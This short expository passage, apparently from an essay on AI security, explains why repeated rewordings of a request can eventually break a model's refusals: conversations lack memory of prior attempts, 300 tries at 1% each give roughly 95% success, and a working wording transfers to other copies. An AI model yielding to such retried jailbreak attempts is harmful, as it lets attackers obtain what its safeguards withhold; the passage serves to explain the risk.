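The mugger may also be able to try again with a model, because a new conversation often starts without any record of the last one, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give him about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. He could then use the successful wording on other copies of the same model.
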